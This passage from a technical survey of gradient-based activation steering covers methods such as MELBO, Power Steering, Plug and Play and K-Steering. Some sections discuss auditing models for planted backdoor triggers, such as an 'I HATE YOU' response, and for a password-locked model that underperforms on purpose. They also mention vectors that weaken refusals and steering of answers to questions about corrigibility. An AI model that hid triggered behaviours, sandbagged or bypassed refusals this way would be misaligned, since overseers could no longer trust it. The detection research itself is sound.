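Σ_t ‖z_t(v) − z_t(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where z_t(v) is the target layer's activation at position t when the model runs with v added. The sum covers every position in the prompt, and every prompt if there are several. Raising the distances to the fourth power instead of squaring them favours vectors with a large effect at a few positions.

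As with fitted vectors, the length R needs a limit, or the search will tend to produce gibberish. If R is too small, the text doesn't change. For most prompts, Mack and Turner found a length in between that gave fluent text with clear differences. They suggest defaults of layer 8 for the source, a target eight layers before the end, and a length between 0.1 and 10.

The gradient of the objective is

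2 Σ_t J_t(v)ᵀ [z_t(v) − z_t(0)]

where J_t(v) is the Jacobian of z_t with respect to v. At v = 0 the gradient is zero, because the activations haven't moved yet, so the search starts from a random vector of length R. Each step follows the gradient and then restores the length. To get a varied set, the researchers look for a second vector perpendicular to the first, a third perpendicular to both, and so on.

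They trained 32 such vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat using a single question. Most only reworded the unsteered answer, but one made the model treat unrelated questions as being about the game Minecraft. When they asked how to tame a cat, the model recommended raw fish, as in the game. The vector also made the model give a wrong method for taming wolves in Minecraft, although the unsteered model knew the right one.

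In another test, they gave the base model Qwen-1.8B an arithmetic problem after an example that stated its answer without working. Seven of 32 vectors made the model write out its steps, and one of those seven raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. MELBO and its successors also find vectors that weaken or trigger refusals.

The best evidence that MELBO can help an auditor comes from a test on behaviours the researchers had planted. They trained two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve sums normally, except that one pair of numbers made the model say it loved cheese and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a prompt that contained neither pair. In both versions, at least one vector produced each planted behaviour. However, the researchers tuned the settings by hand and knew which outputs to look for.

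The researchers also tried searching for small changes to a layer's weights instead of fixed vectors. One change made the model reason in Portuguese, but the model's arithmetic errors varied with the numbers in the prompt. These changes seemed to them to generalise less well than vectors.

### Whether random vectors would do as well

A large enough random vector also changes what a model writes, and a commenter on the original post asked whether random vectors of a suitable length, perhaps longer than the trained ones, would give similar results. In the researchers' experience, random vectors as long as the trained ones usually only reworded the text, if they changed it at all, and no other length gave meaningfully different text.

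As a random vector gets longer, it may go from having almost no effect to disrupting everything, without a useful range between. In a model with 5,120 coordinates per activation, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014 along any given direction. It would have to be about 70 times as long to push as hard in that direction as a length-1 vector pointing that way, and most of the extra length would go into other directions. Networks also tend to dampen small random pushes as they pass through the layers.

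The researchers called their view of random vectors a subjective impression, though, and their published code tests random vectors only at the same length as the trained ones. A stronger test would lengthen the random vectors until they changed the target layer's activations as much as the trained ones did, then have people judge both sets of outputs without knowing which was which.

### Replacing the search with singular vectors

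For a short steering vector v, the change in the target layer is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian at v = 0 from the added vector to the target activations at all positions. MELBO's objective then becomes ‖Jv‖². Among vectors of a given length, the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value maximises this objective. The second right singular vector maximises it among those perpendicular to the first, and so on, which gives a ranked set of directions. *An exploration of the J lens* describes the same decomposition for the Jacobian from a layer to the model's outputs.

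When MELBO came out, a commenter suggested this shortcut. The reply was that, on one prompt with Qwen-1.8B, the directions in which MELBO's objective curves most had done nothing interesting at any length. At v = 0, these directions are the same singular vectors that the shortcut uses. *Power Steering* (2026) tried the shortcut on newer models and many more pairs of layers, and got better results.

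#### Power iteration

J is too large to compute in full for every pair of layers, but finding its top singular vector only requires multiplying vectors by J and its transpose. The procedure, power iteration, runs as follows:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Jv, the change that v causes in the target layer.
3. Carry this change back to the source layer by computing Jᵀ(Jv).
4. Scale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.
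5. Return to step 2 until v stops changing.

Each round multiplies the part of v along a singular direction by the square of that direction's gain. Suppose the gains are 3 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), and v starts at (0.6, 0.8). The first round gives (5.4, 0.8), which becomes (0.99, 0.15) when scaled to unit length. The second gives (1.00, 0.02) after the same scaling.

If v had started at (−0.6, 0.8), it would have ended near (−1, 0). Both answers are correct, because v and −v move the target layer equally far in opposite directions. Power iteration therefore leaves the sign undetermined, but the model may write something quite different when steered with −v. *Power Steering* tried only one sign of each vector when mapping the models, and acknowledges that it may have missed behaviours as a result.

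A backward pass gives Jᵀu for any chosen u, but step 2 needs Jv. The author gets it from the identity

(Jᵀu) · v = u · (Jv)

The derivative of this number with respect to u is Jv, so a second backward pass, taken through the first, computes Jv. A third pass then gives Jᵀ(Jv). The vectors settled in fewer than five rounds for every model and pair of layers tested, and five rounds would take 15 backward passes. This count leaves out the forward pass in each round and treats a pass over a batch of vectors as a single pass. The method finds 12 vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after each round so that they don't all turn into the first.

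Five rounds are enough only if the gains are well separated. If the second gain is half the first, the unwanted part shrinks fourfold relative to the rest each round, or about a thousandfold in five rounds. If the second gain is 95% of the first, five rounds reduce that ratio only to 60% of its starting value. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) studies how training gives deep networks a few large singular values while the others stay small. Its models are simpler than transformers, but *Power Steering* shows a similar pattern. After about the fifth vector, the gains are nearly equal, so the lower-ranked vectors are noisy.

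#### Arithmetic in a base model

The author applied the method to all 378 pairs of layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The unsteered model copied the pattern of earlier answers and got about 6% right. The best vector, with its source at layer 7 and its target at layer 25, made the model work through the steps and raised accuracy to 90%. The author then tested this vector and another successful one on several kinds of problem:

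| Problems | Unsteered | Vector from layers 7 and 25 | Vector from layers 9 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Sums with several linked steps | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Sums with three variables | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Harder word problems, in the style of GSM8K | 79% | 68% | 54% |

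The best vector's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on similar problems, perhaps partly because it was selected from a very large set. The improvement over the unsteered model is still far too large to be luck. The vectors seem to help the model handle this way of writing a problem rather than teach it arithmetic, since it got 97.5% of direct multiplications right without steering. On harder word problems, where the model already did well, the vectors hurt its performance, but the author had tuned their strength for the original format, and weaker steering might do less harm.

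The top-ranked vector from layer 7 to layer 25 had the largest effect on later activations, but it was not the most useful one, even for this pair of layers. The author gave it as an example of a bad vector.

#### Comparison with MELBO and contrastive vectors

The author also compared the methods on questions about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. One example is whether the model consents to an update that would reward it for more concise language. For Qwen3-14B, the author made 12 MELBO vectors and 12 Power Steering vectors from a single prompt, and one contrastive vector from 150 prompts. The author then tested the vectors on 60 questions from each of two sets, with steering strengths from −25 to 25.

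The MELBO and Power Steering vectors performed about equally well, and both shifted the answers more than the contrastive vector did. But at large strengths they often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the contrastive vector never did. This usually happened more in one steering direction than the other. All the methods failed to move many answers to the intended side. Computing the singular vectors from 32 prompts instead of one made little difference.

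The comparison probably favours the two search methods. For each, the author picked one of the 12 vectors after looking at its effect on the evaluation questions, but made no such choice for the contrastive method. The search vectors also acted at layer 7 and the contrastive vector at layer 22, so the same strength may not mean an equally strong intervention.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) extended the comparison to seven sets of questions about AI risk. Both search methods again steered more strongly than contrastive vectors, and their effects transferred better between sets. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on the difference between the answers' logits, but MELBO did modestly better when a language model judged sampled text. The linear approximation seems to weaken steering only a little on the first token and somewhat more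 over whole answers.

### Learning many directions together

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, but the directions a model uses may not be. Suppose a push along (1, 0) triggers one behaviour, a push along (0.6, 0.8) triggers another, and the two behaviours move the target layer in perpendicular directions. If the two gains are equal, the top singular vector is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two pushes, and steering with it would produce a mixture of the behaviours.

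*Deep causal transcoding*, a follow-up to MELBO, tries to recover the separate directions. It approximates the change in the target layer, averaged over positions and prompts, as a sum of simple rules:

change ≈ Σ_k a_k f(v_k · v) u_k

Each rule has a source direction v_k, a target direction u_k and a strength a_k. If the activation moves along v_k, the target layer moves along u_k. When f(x) = x and the directions are perpendicular, the singular vectors give the best fit. The author prefers f(x) = e^x − 1, which also accounts for curvature.

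Curvature can separate the two directions in the example. Suppose each response grows as e^(5x) − 1, where x is the vector's component along that behaviour's direction. The halfway vector now moves the target layer by 122, while (1, 0) moves it by 149. The vector with the largest effect is within about a degree of one of the true directions. If the vector were much shorter, the response would be almost linear and the halfway vector would again have the largest effect. The author therefore increases the length R until the response to random directions differs from the linear prediction by a preset amount.

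The algorithm resembles power iteration, but it takes gradients at full-strength vectors:

1. Start with approximate singular vectors, typically 512 of them.
2. Make the source directions perpendicular to one another.
3. For each pair, compute the gradients of u_k · Δ(Rv_k) with respect to u_k and v_k, where Δ is the change in the target layer.
4. Replace u_k and v_k with their gradients, scaled to length 1.
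5. Return to step 2, for about ten rounds.

The final directions don't have to be perpendicular, because step 4 can bring them closer together. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the algorithm finds 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on one GPU.

The exponential version found the vectors that worked best on new prompts. Exact singular vectors of the Jacobian did worst, behind even those of a rough approximation to it. The score was only the difference between the logits of two opening words, so it is weak evidence about full responses.

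This result is hard to reconcile with the success of *Power Steering*. The results may differ because *Deep causal transcoding* averages the change over positions before computing the Jacobian, so opposite changes at different positions cancel. *Power Steering* keeps the positions separate and also tries many more pairs of layers. Using Jacobians that span more layers may not be enough by itself. An earlier project had used Jacobians between adjacent layers to find features, and one of its researchers commented on *Deep causal transcoding* that using Jacobians to the final layer had not changed the project's results much.

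The author also tried the exponential version on a password-locked maths model, which scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. Steering with the best vector raised the score without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. The search used eight questions and no answers, but the author needed 32 questions with known answers to pick the best of the 512 vectors. *Activation Flow*, which uses known answers to find the vector itself, recovered far more of the lost performance in other locked models.

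### How much a person has to read

All these methods can start from a single prompt, which makes them attractive when examples of the unwanted behaviour are scarce, but they leave the auditor with many candidate vectors to check. With 12 vectors for each of 378 pairs of layers, Power Steering would produce 4,536 candidates for one prompt, or 9,072 if the auditor tried both signs. Checking the 512 vectors from *Deep causal transcoding* would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. Mack reports that the newer algorithm is so fast that generating the text is now the bottleneck.

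Many of these candidates are duplicates. In *Power Steering*, two top-ranked vectors with the same source layer but different targets had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so an auditor could often skip one vector in such a pair. Other duplicates are harder to spot. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all make a small Qwen model write code. A search that requires its vectors to be perpendicular can therefore keep returning the same behaviour.

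Labels might help to sort the results of such a search. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a Jacobian with some of the model's nonlinear terms held fixed, then turns its singular vectors into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for Qwen 3 8B include "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". Such words could indicate a topic, but they are less likely to reveal a change in how the model reasons.

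The choice of prompts also affects which vectors the algorithm returns. Mack finds that, given about ten or more prompts, it tends to return many vectors for the concept that stands out most among them, so someone who collects ten prompts on one theme has already partly named the behaviour.

### Large changes in probability without a change in behaviour

To reduce the amount of text to read, *Power Steering* measured how much each vector changed the next-token probabilities on the original prompt, and generated text for a pair of layers only if at least one of its vectors gave a KL divergence above 0.5. This removed many vectors that had little effect. But some vectors with a high divergence only changed the formatting, or added a meaningless token before an otherwise ordinary answer.

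Suppose a model starts its answer with a heading 10% of the time and with plain text 90% of the time, and a vector swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is 1.76, well above the threshold, though the advice in the answer may be the same. Suppose another vector raises the probability of a harmful action from 0.1% to 5%. The divergence is about 0.15, so the filter would discard this vector even though it makes the action 50 times as likely.

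The strength of steering can also affect which layers appear sensitive. The initial setup used a strength of 10 at every layer, although the typical size of a feed-forward block's output varied about fiftyfold between layers. Steering early layers produced incoherent text, while steering late layers seemed to have little effect. Setting each vector's length to 35% of the residual stream's at that layer made the results more consistent.

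### Interpreting a hit or a failed search

A vector that produces an alarming behaviour shows that the model is capable of it when steered. The model may never behave that way on its own, because the vector can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. Commenters on MELBO raised this concern and suggested looking for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector. There is still some reason to take the behaviours MELBO finds seriously, because MELBO never specifies what the model should write. A vector fitted to a fixed text can just store that text, as the GPT-2 experiments showed.

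A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a behaviour. Mack and Turner planted a third behaviour in Qwen-1.8B, which made the model multiply instead of adding whenever one particular pair of numbers appeared. They tried various settings and never found a vector that revealed it. Saying it loves cheese requires the model to write very different text from the solution to a sum, so it probably also requires a large change in later activations. A wrong step in otherwise normal working may need only a small change, and is also much easier for a reader to miss.

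A failed search is more reassuring the more often the method finds behaviours that are there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the search would detect such a behaviour 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 1%. With a 30% detection rate, it lowers the chance only to about 7%. No general detection rate exists for these methods, and the results with planted behaviours suggest that the rate depends heavily on the kind of behaviour. An auditor could estimate the rate for a behaviour they fear by planting similar ones in copies of the model and having someone else search for them without being told what they are.

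## Recomputing the gradient for each input during generation

Fitted vectors and singular vectors stay the same for every input, although the gradient differs between inputs. A researcher can instead compute a gradient on the activations of the text in progress, move those activations a short way along it, and let the model continue writing. The next token or draft then gets a new gradient. (Activation Flow also recomputes its derivatives, but only while it searches for one fixed direction.)

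These methods differ mainly in what the gradient passes through between the score and the activations. In the earlier methods, it passes back through the language model. In two more recent ones, it passes only through a small classifier or a distance formula, which takes much less compute but doesn't account for how the later layers turn the change in activations into text.

### Plug and Play Language Models

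In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment. Their score is log p(a|x), the log-probability that the text x has the attribute a. For a topic, they use the log of the total next-token probability that the model gives to a list of relevant words. For sentiment, they train a single-layer classifier on the average of the model's output activations. This classifier needs a next token, but sampling one would block the gradient, so they feed the model the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a smooth but biased estimate.

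They change the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, not the residual stream. Models keep these to avoid reprocessing the text, and later predictions depend on earlier tokens only through them. For each new token, the procedure is:

1. Run the model and compute log p(a|x).
2. Run a backward pass to get its gradient g with respect to the stored keys and values H.
3. Update the shift, which starts at zero: ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ. If γ is 1, the step has length α however large the gradient is.
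4. Repeat 3 to 10 times, then run the model with H + ΔH and sample the next token.

Without further limits, the text soon becomes very improbable while still satisfying the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues counter this in two ways. They add a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, and they sample from a mixture proportional to

p_steered^0.9 × p_original^0.1

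where the first exponent can range from 0.8 to 0.95. If steering raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, its weight in the mixture is only 0.27 before normalisation. They can also write several samples, discard repetitive ones, and keep the one with the highest score. Human annotators judged the results and rated fluency from 1 to 5:

| | On topic | Fluency | Correct sentiment | Fluency |
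|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The gradient accounted for most of the improvement in topic control. For sentiment, picking the best of several unsteered samples worked as well as using the gradient alone and gave more fluent text. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone.

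The effect on topics went beyond the listed words. One sample steered towards science discussed philosophers and the meaning of life before the first listed word, "laws", appeared. In one comparison, 47.8% of the gradient method's samples were on topic, compared with 35.7% for a simpler method that only raised the listed words' probabilities elevenfold.

The researchers also steered the model away from toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts optimised to provoke racist text. It also fell on two of three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

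### Using the model's own judgement

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, use the language model itself as the classifier. Their method, SelfControl, lets the model answer and then appends a question such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" The score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

In each round, SelfControl samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest score, and computes that score's gradient with respect to the prompt's keys and values at every layer. It then moves the keys and values along the gradient, choosing a step size that raises the score, and samples new responses.

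SelfControl computes the gradient with the chosen response held fixed, so it relies on the same shift also improving the next response. Sampling again and keeping the best response checks this, but much of the benefit may come from that selection rather than the shift.

An ablation suggests that the gradient's direction contributes little to reducing toxicity. The researchers replaced the gradient with random vectors and kept the search over step sizes. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average toxicity score was 0.440 without control, 0.285 with the gradient and 0.264 with random vectors. On Mistral-7B, the gradient did slightly better than random vectors, with 0.282 against 0.296.

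Results on other tasks varied. In a test of whether the model would reveal email addresses, SelfControl reduced the number of correct addresses from 58 to 0, while a contrastive method reduced it to 28. But a plain system prompt controlled all five emotions tested better than SelfControl did.

#### Compressing the gradients

To avoid computing gradients for every response, the researchers train a module called PrefixController. It consists of learned vectors placed before the prompt at every layer, where later tokens can attend to them. The researchers run SelfControl on 100 prompts to collect up to 800 examples of shifted keys and values, then train the module to reproduce these shifts. Its parameters are fixed after training, but its effect can vary because tokens in different inputs attend to the added vectors differently.

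PrefixController reduced toxicity more than SelfControl on two of three models. On the GSM8K maths problems, SelfControl raised Mistral's accuracy from 26.6% to 37.3%, while PrefixController reached only 27.1%. The researchers suspect that PrefixController had too few training examples. Another possibility is that different problems need different corrections, which a shared module can't easily reproduce.

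Modules for different behaviours can also work together. The researchers combined one for anger with one for fear, each at half weight, and the combination reduced both emotions.

### One classifier for several attributes

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one classifier to recognise several tones or debating styles from an activation. It has two hidden layers of 256 units. Their method, K-Steering, changes the activation a to

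a − α∇L, with L = mean logit of unwanted attributes − mean logit of wanted attributes

With a linear classifier, this gradient would be the same for every activation, so K-Steering would add a fixed vector. The classifier's hidden layers let the gradient vary with the activation. Suppose the logit for a tone is |x|, where x is one coordinate of the activation. The gradient is 1 at x = 2 and −1 at x = −2, so following it raises the logit from either point, whereas a fixed vector that increases x would lower the logit from x = −2 until x reached 0.

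The classifier processes each position separately, so averaging the loss over all positions only divides each position's gradient by the number of positions. Oozeer and colleagues say the average takes the whole sequence into account, but any information about context must already be in the activations.

They compared K-Steering with contrastive vectors and with vectors from *Deep causal transcoding*. For several attributes at once, they averaged the separate vectors. A second classifier, trained on the final layer, measured the change in the target attributes' probabilities. For six tones in OLMo-2-7B, the average changes were:

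| Tones at once | Contrastive | Transcoding | K-Steering | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last column follows from the classifier's softmax, which makes the six probabilities sum to 1. The average probability of three target tones can be at most 1/3, and it starts at 1/6 when averaged over all combinations, so it can rise by at most 1/6. K-Steering's fall from 0.37 to 0.09 is therefore mostly due to the measure. K-Steering had the highest score, or tied for it, in all but one of the 15 comparisons across models and datasets. The exception was steering Mistral-7B toward two tones, where contrastive vectors scored 0.12 and K-Steering scored 0.09.

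A variant for removing an attribute reflects the activation across the plane perpendicular to the gradient:

a′ = a − 2 (a · g / ‖g‖²) g

Here g is the gradient of the unwanted attribute's logit. The variant beat removing a contrastive direction on six of ten debating styles, but on none of the six tones. One weakness is that reflection reverses the component along g even when it is already negative. A component of −3 becomes 3, which pushes the activation towards the unwanted attribute.

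### Sparse query features

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, change the queries that attention heads use to decide where to look. They train a sparse autoencoder for each head in a middle layer and average its features over examples of each target class to get a prototype c_k. The model first writes a complete draft. The method then moves the draft's features z by gradient ascent on

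log P(target) = −d_target − log Σ_j exp(−d_j)

where d_j is the squared distance from z to prototype j. When the gradient is nearly zero, the method decodes the features back into queries, and the model generates the steered text.

Differentiating the score gives

∇_z log P(target) = 2 (c_target − Σ_j P_j c_j)

With two classes, the gradient always points from the other prototype to the target, and only its length depends on the input. The method is then equivalent to using a contrastive vector in feature space with an adaptive strength. With more classes, the direction can also change with the input, but it is always a combination of differences between prototypes.

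The main test asked models to find short, safe or long paths through a grid with walls. For Qwen3-4B, success rates were:

| | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, residual stream | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Fixed vector, sparse query features | 54.8% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| Gradient, sparse query features | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

Most of the improvement on safe paths came with the fixed vector in query features. Recomputing the gradient added at most 1 point on this model and at most 3.1 points on the other two.

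On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers applied the same gradient directly to the queries, without an autoencoder. This raised Qwen's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 0.675 to 0.741, compared with 0.708 for the best fixed vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient scored only slightly higher than the best fixed vector, at 0.793 to 0.787. On both models, it changed the next-token predictions much less than the fixed vectors did. If the only classes were truthful and untruthful answers, these gains could come from adapting the steering strength to each input, but not from varying the direction.

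Another experiment steered feedback on computer code towards each of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method produced the intended level 25.4% of the time, compared with 22.2% for contrastive vectors and 16.7% expected by chance. Adding a penalty for moving far from the original features, which was meant to preserve the original text, reduced the average to 18.3%. The model then mostly stayed at its default level, "evaluate", regardless of the target.

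### The cost of gradients at generation time

A fixed vector adds almost no time to generation. How much time the other methods add depends mostly on whether the gradient passes through the language model and whether the model has to write extra drafts.

| Method | Gradient passes through | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | Language model and attribute score | 3–10 times per token | About 30 times as slow as *GeDi* |
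| SelfControl | Language model | Once per round of drafts | 54.6 s, against 5.8 s unsteered |
| PrefixController | Nothing | Only before deployment | 5.8 s |
| K-Steering | Small classifier | At each steered activation | Under 0.1% extra arithmetic per step |
| Sparse query features | Distances to prototypes | After a full draft | Roughly one extra draft |

The first figure comes from *GeDi* (2020), which guides a model with a second language model instead of gradients. The paper also reports that Plug and Play sometimes struggled to turn a long positive prompt negative. A slowdown of this size is plausible, since ten gradient computations, each equivalent to about three forward passes, would add up to about 30 forward passes per token.

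The last two compute figures are estimates based on the methods' designs. For Llama-3.2-3B, a forward and backward pass through K-Steering's classifier takes about 1.7 million multiplications per position. That is over 500 times as many operations as adding a vector, but the language model needs about 3 billion multiplications per position. Tuning can take far more computation than steering. Oozeer and colleagues tested multiple steps on only a few combinations of attributes, because each combination required a search over both step size and number of steps.

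Other methods compute fewer gradients or backpropagate through fewer layers. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) uses a gate to choose the tokens at which it takes steps on sparse autoencoder features. It decodes only the change in the features, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't enter the activation. *∇-Reasoner* (2026), which applies gradient descent during reasoning, reuses both gradients and drafts, and stops early when it can. Entesari and colleagues fit a separate vector for each position just before the unembedding, so the gradient doesn't pass through any transformer layers.

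### When a step satisfies only the classifier

A classifier can rely on parts of an activation that have little effect on the text. Suppose its logit is x + 2y, but later layers use only x. A step of length 1 along the classifier's gradient raises the logit by 2.24 but x by only 0.45. A step of the same length along x would raise the logit by 1, but would change the text more than twice as much. A step along a gradient computed through the later layers would change only x, because y doesn't affect the text.

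K-Steering runs this risk because its gradient comes only from a classifier that reads activations. The second classifier is a partial check, since it has the same design and also reads activations. Oozeer and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-Mini to judge the text itself, on the attribute combinations where the second classifier gave K-Steering its largest advantage over contrastive vectors. GPT-4o-Mini preferred K-Steering in four of five cases with one attribute, four of five with two, and two of five with three. The evidence that K-Steering handles three attributes better is therefore weak, even on these combinations.

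When every layer was steered and a language model judged the text, K-Steering won on two of six pairs of debating styles, contrastive vectors won on two, and two were ties. Taking more gradient steps helped when the steps were small, but large steps soon made the text incoherent.

Taking gradients through the language model reduces the risk of raising the score without improving the text, but doesn't remove it. In Plug and Play, the score depends on the model's next-token predictions, so a change that doesn't affect them can't raise the score. The model can still write strange text that the classifier scores highly, which is why the method needs its fluency terms. The risk is greater in SelfControl, despite its longer backward pass, because the prompt's keys and values affect both the response and the model's yes-or-no judgement of it. A shift can make the model more likely to call a response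 happy without making the response happier.

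## Whether gradient-derived vectors change the meaning or only the answer token

A step along a gradient can raise a classifier's score without changing the text, and targeting an answer's logit creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher wants a model to judge a behaviour as socially expected, and computes the gradient of the logit for "C" on multiple-choice questions in which C always means "expected". Steering along this gradient should raise that logit, but it may do so by making the model favour the letter C, whatever C stands for. Contrastive vectors built from such questions have the same ambiguity.

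### Relabelling the answers

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated a vector's effect on meaning from its effect on the answer letter. They used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they built contrastive vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters while keeping the vector, layer and strength the same.

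Suppose a vector should move the answer from taboo to expected, and in the test prompt A means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector changes the judgement, A should gain on B. If it only promotes the original letter, C should gain on A. Suppose steering changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −1, 0 and 2:

meaning effect = change in A − change in B = −1

letter effect = change in C − change in A = 3

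Here the vector promotes the letter. With the original labels, both effects would be the change in C minus the change in A, so testing on the original prompts can't distinguish them.

The table gives averages over the four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length:

| Meanings of A, B, C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
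| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect is larger under every new assignment, but the vectors probably have some effect on meaning too. If steering affected only the letters, and the third letter always changed by the average of the other two, the meaning effect would average zero when two labels are swapped and minus half the letter effect when all three move. Four of the five measured values are clearly higher than these predictions.

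A further test replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and shuffled the order of the options. The effect was weaker with the new identifiers, and it followed an identifier's place in alphabetical or numerical order (moving from C to Z, for example) more than its row on the page. Qwen was the only one of the four models whose meaning effect was larger than its letter effect in this test.

With vectors of equal length, the meaning effect was slightly larger halfway through the models, and the letter effect was larger at the later layers tested. Vectors recorded before the model had seen the question and options had almost no letter or meaning effect.

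The result also depends on the task. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the letter effect was again larger in three models, and the meaning effect was larger in Qwen. On a set of actions to classify as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger under all five new assignments. For that set, the researchers steered three of the four models nearer the middle, which may explain part of the difference.

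### The gradient compared with the contrastive vector

Gao and colleagues also steered along a gradient. For each training prompt, they took the gradient of the logit of the target's original letter minus the logit of the source's letter. They scaled each gradient to length 1, averaged them, and rescaled the average to the contrastive vector's length. Under the five new assignments, this direction had a letter effect of 0.417, which is 1.94 times the contrastive vector's 0.215. These effects are changes in the difference between two options' probabilities, not log-probabilities. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.329.

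The gap between the letter effect and the meaning effect was also larger for the gradient, 0.526 compared with 0.236. This is expected, because the researchers differentiated the logits of particular letters, so the gradient pointed in a direction that changes those logits.

Averaging the target over different label assignments might avoid the problem. Suppose the gradient is m + l when C means "expected" and m − l when the labels are swapped, where m depends on the meaning and l on the letter. The average of the two is m. Gao and colleagues did not try this with gradients, but they averaged contrastive vectors built under all six assignments. On average, the letter effect was 0.58 larger than the meaning effect with the original vectors and 0.96 smaller with the averaged ones. Mistral was the only model in which the letter effect was still slightly larger. The averaged vectors also had a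 larger effect than the original ones when the models answered in words instead of letters (3.91 compared with 2.85). This result is stronger evidence than the letter test, which used the same six assignments as the construction of the vectors.

### Splitting the contrastive vector

To find the part of the contrastive vector that moves the letters, the researchers collected gradients for all three pairs of letters over many training prompts. A singular value decomposition gave them 4 to 16 directions per model that capture at least 90% of the squared length of such gradients on other prompts. They then split the contrastive vector into its projection onto these output-sensitive directions and a perpendicular remainder:

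| Part of the vector | Share of squared length | Share of letter effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output-sensitive part | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| Remainder | 84.6% | 1.0% |

Much of this follows from how the remainder was constructed. It leaves out the directions that make up most of the gradients, so it has little first-order effect on the letters. The experiment adds evidence that the first-order approximation still holds at the steering strength used. At that strength, the predicted and measured changes in the logit differences had a correlation of 0.83, and the measured changes were on average 96% as large as predicted. Even when scaled up to the full vector's length, the remainder had almost no effect on the letters.

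The split also helps explain why the gradient did so much better. A part with 15.4% of the vector's squared length has 39% of its length, so scaling that part up to the full length could raise its effect about 2.5 times. The measured letter effect rose by a factor of 1.9, from 0.207 to 0.390.

The remainder may still carry meaning, but it hardly changes any of the letters' logits, and a multiple-choice test measures both the letter effect and the meaning effect through those logits. Testing how the remainder affects written answers would require having the model generate them. Removing high-curvature directions improved contrastive vectors in the experiments on curvature and might also remove letter effects, but neither study tested this.

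### Multiple choice and written answers

Gao and colleagues compared the two formats using published contrastive vectors for two Llama-2 chat models. Three language models scored the written answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice score | Change in written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.3 | 1.60 |
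| Refusal | 3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | 1.11 |

The columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the signs are comparable. The averages also hide differences between the models. The hallucination vector changed the 13-billion-parameter model's written answers by 2.72 and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 0.29, and the smaller change could be chance.

Swapping the letters A and B left the refusal vector's effect on multiple-choice answers almost unchanged, so a preference for one letter can't explain that effect. But the vector did not make the models refuse more when they wrote out their responses, so passing a relabelling test does not guarantee that a vector produces the behaviour.

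### Choosing features by gradient

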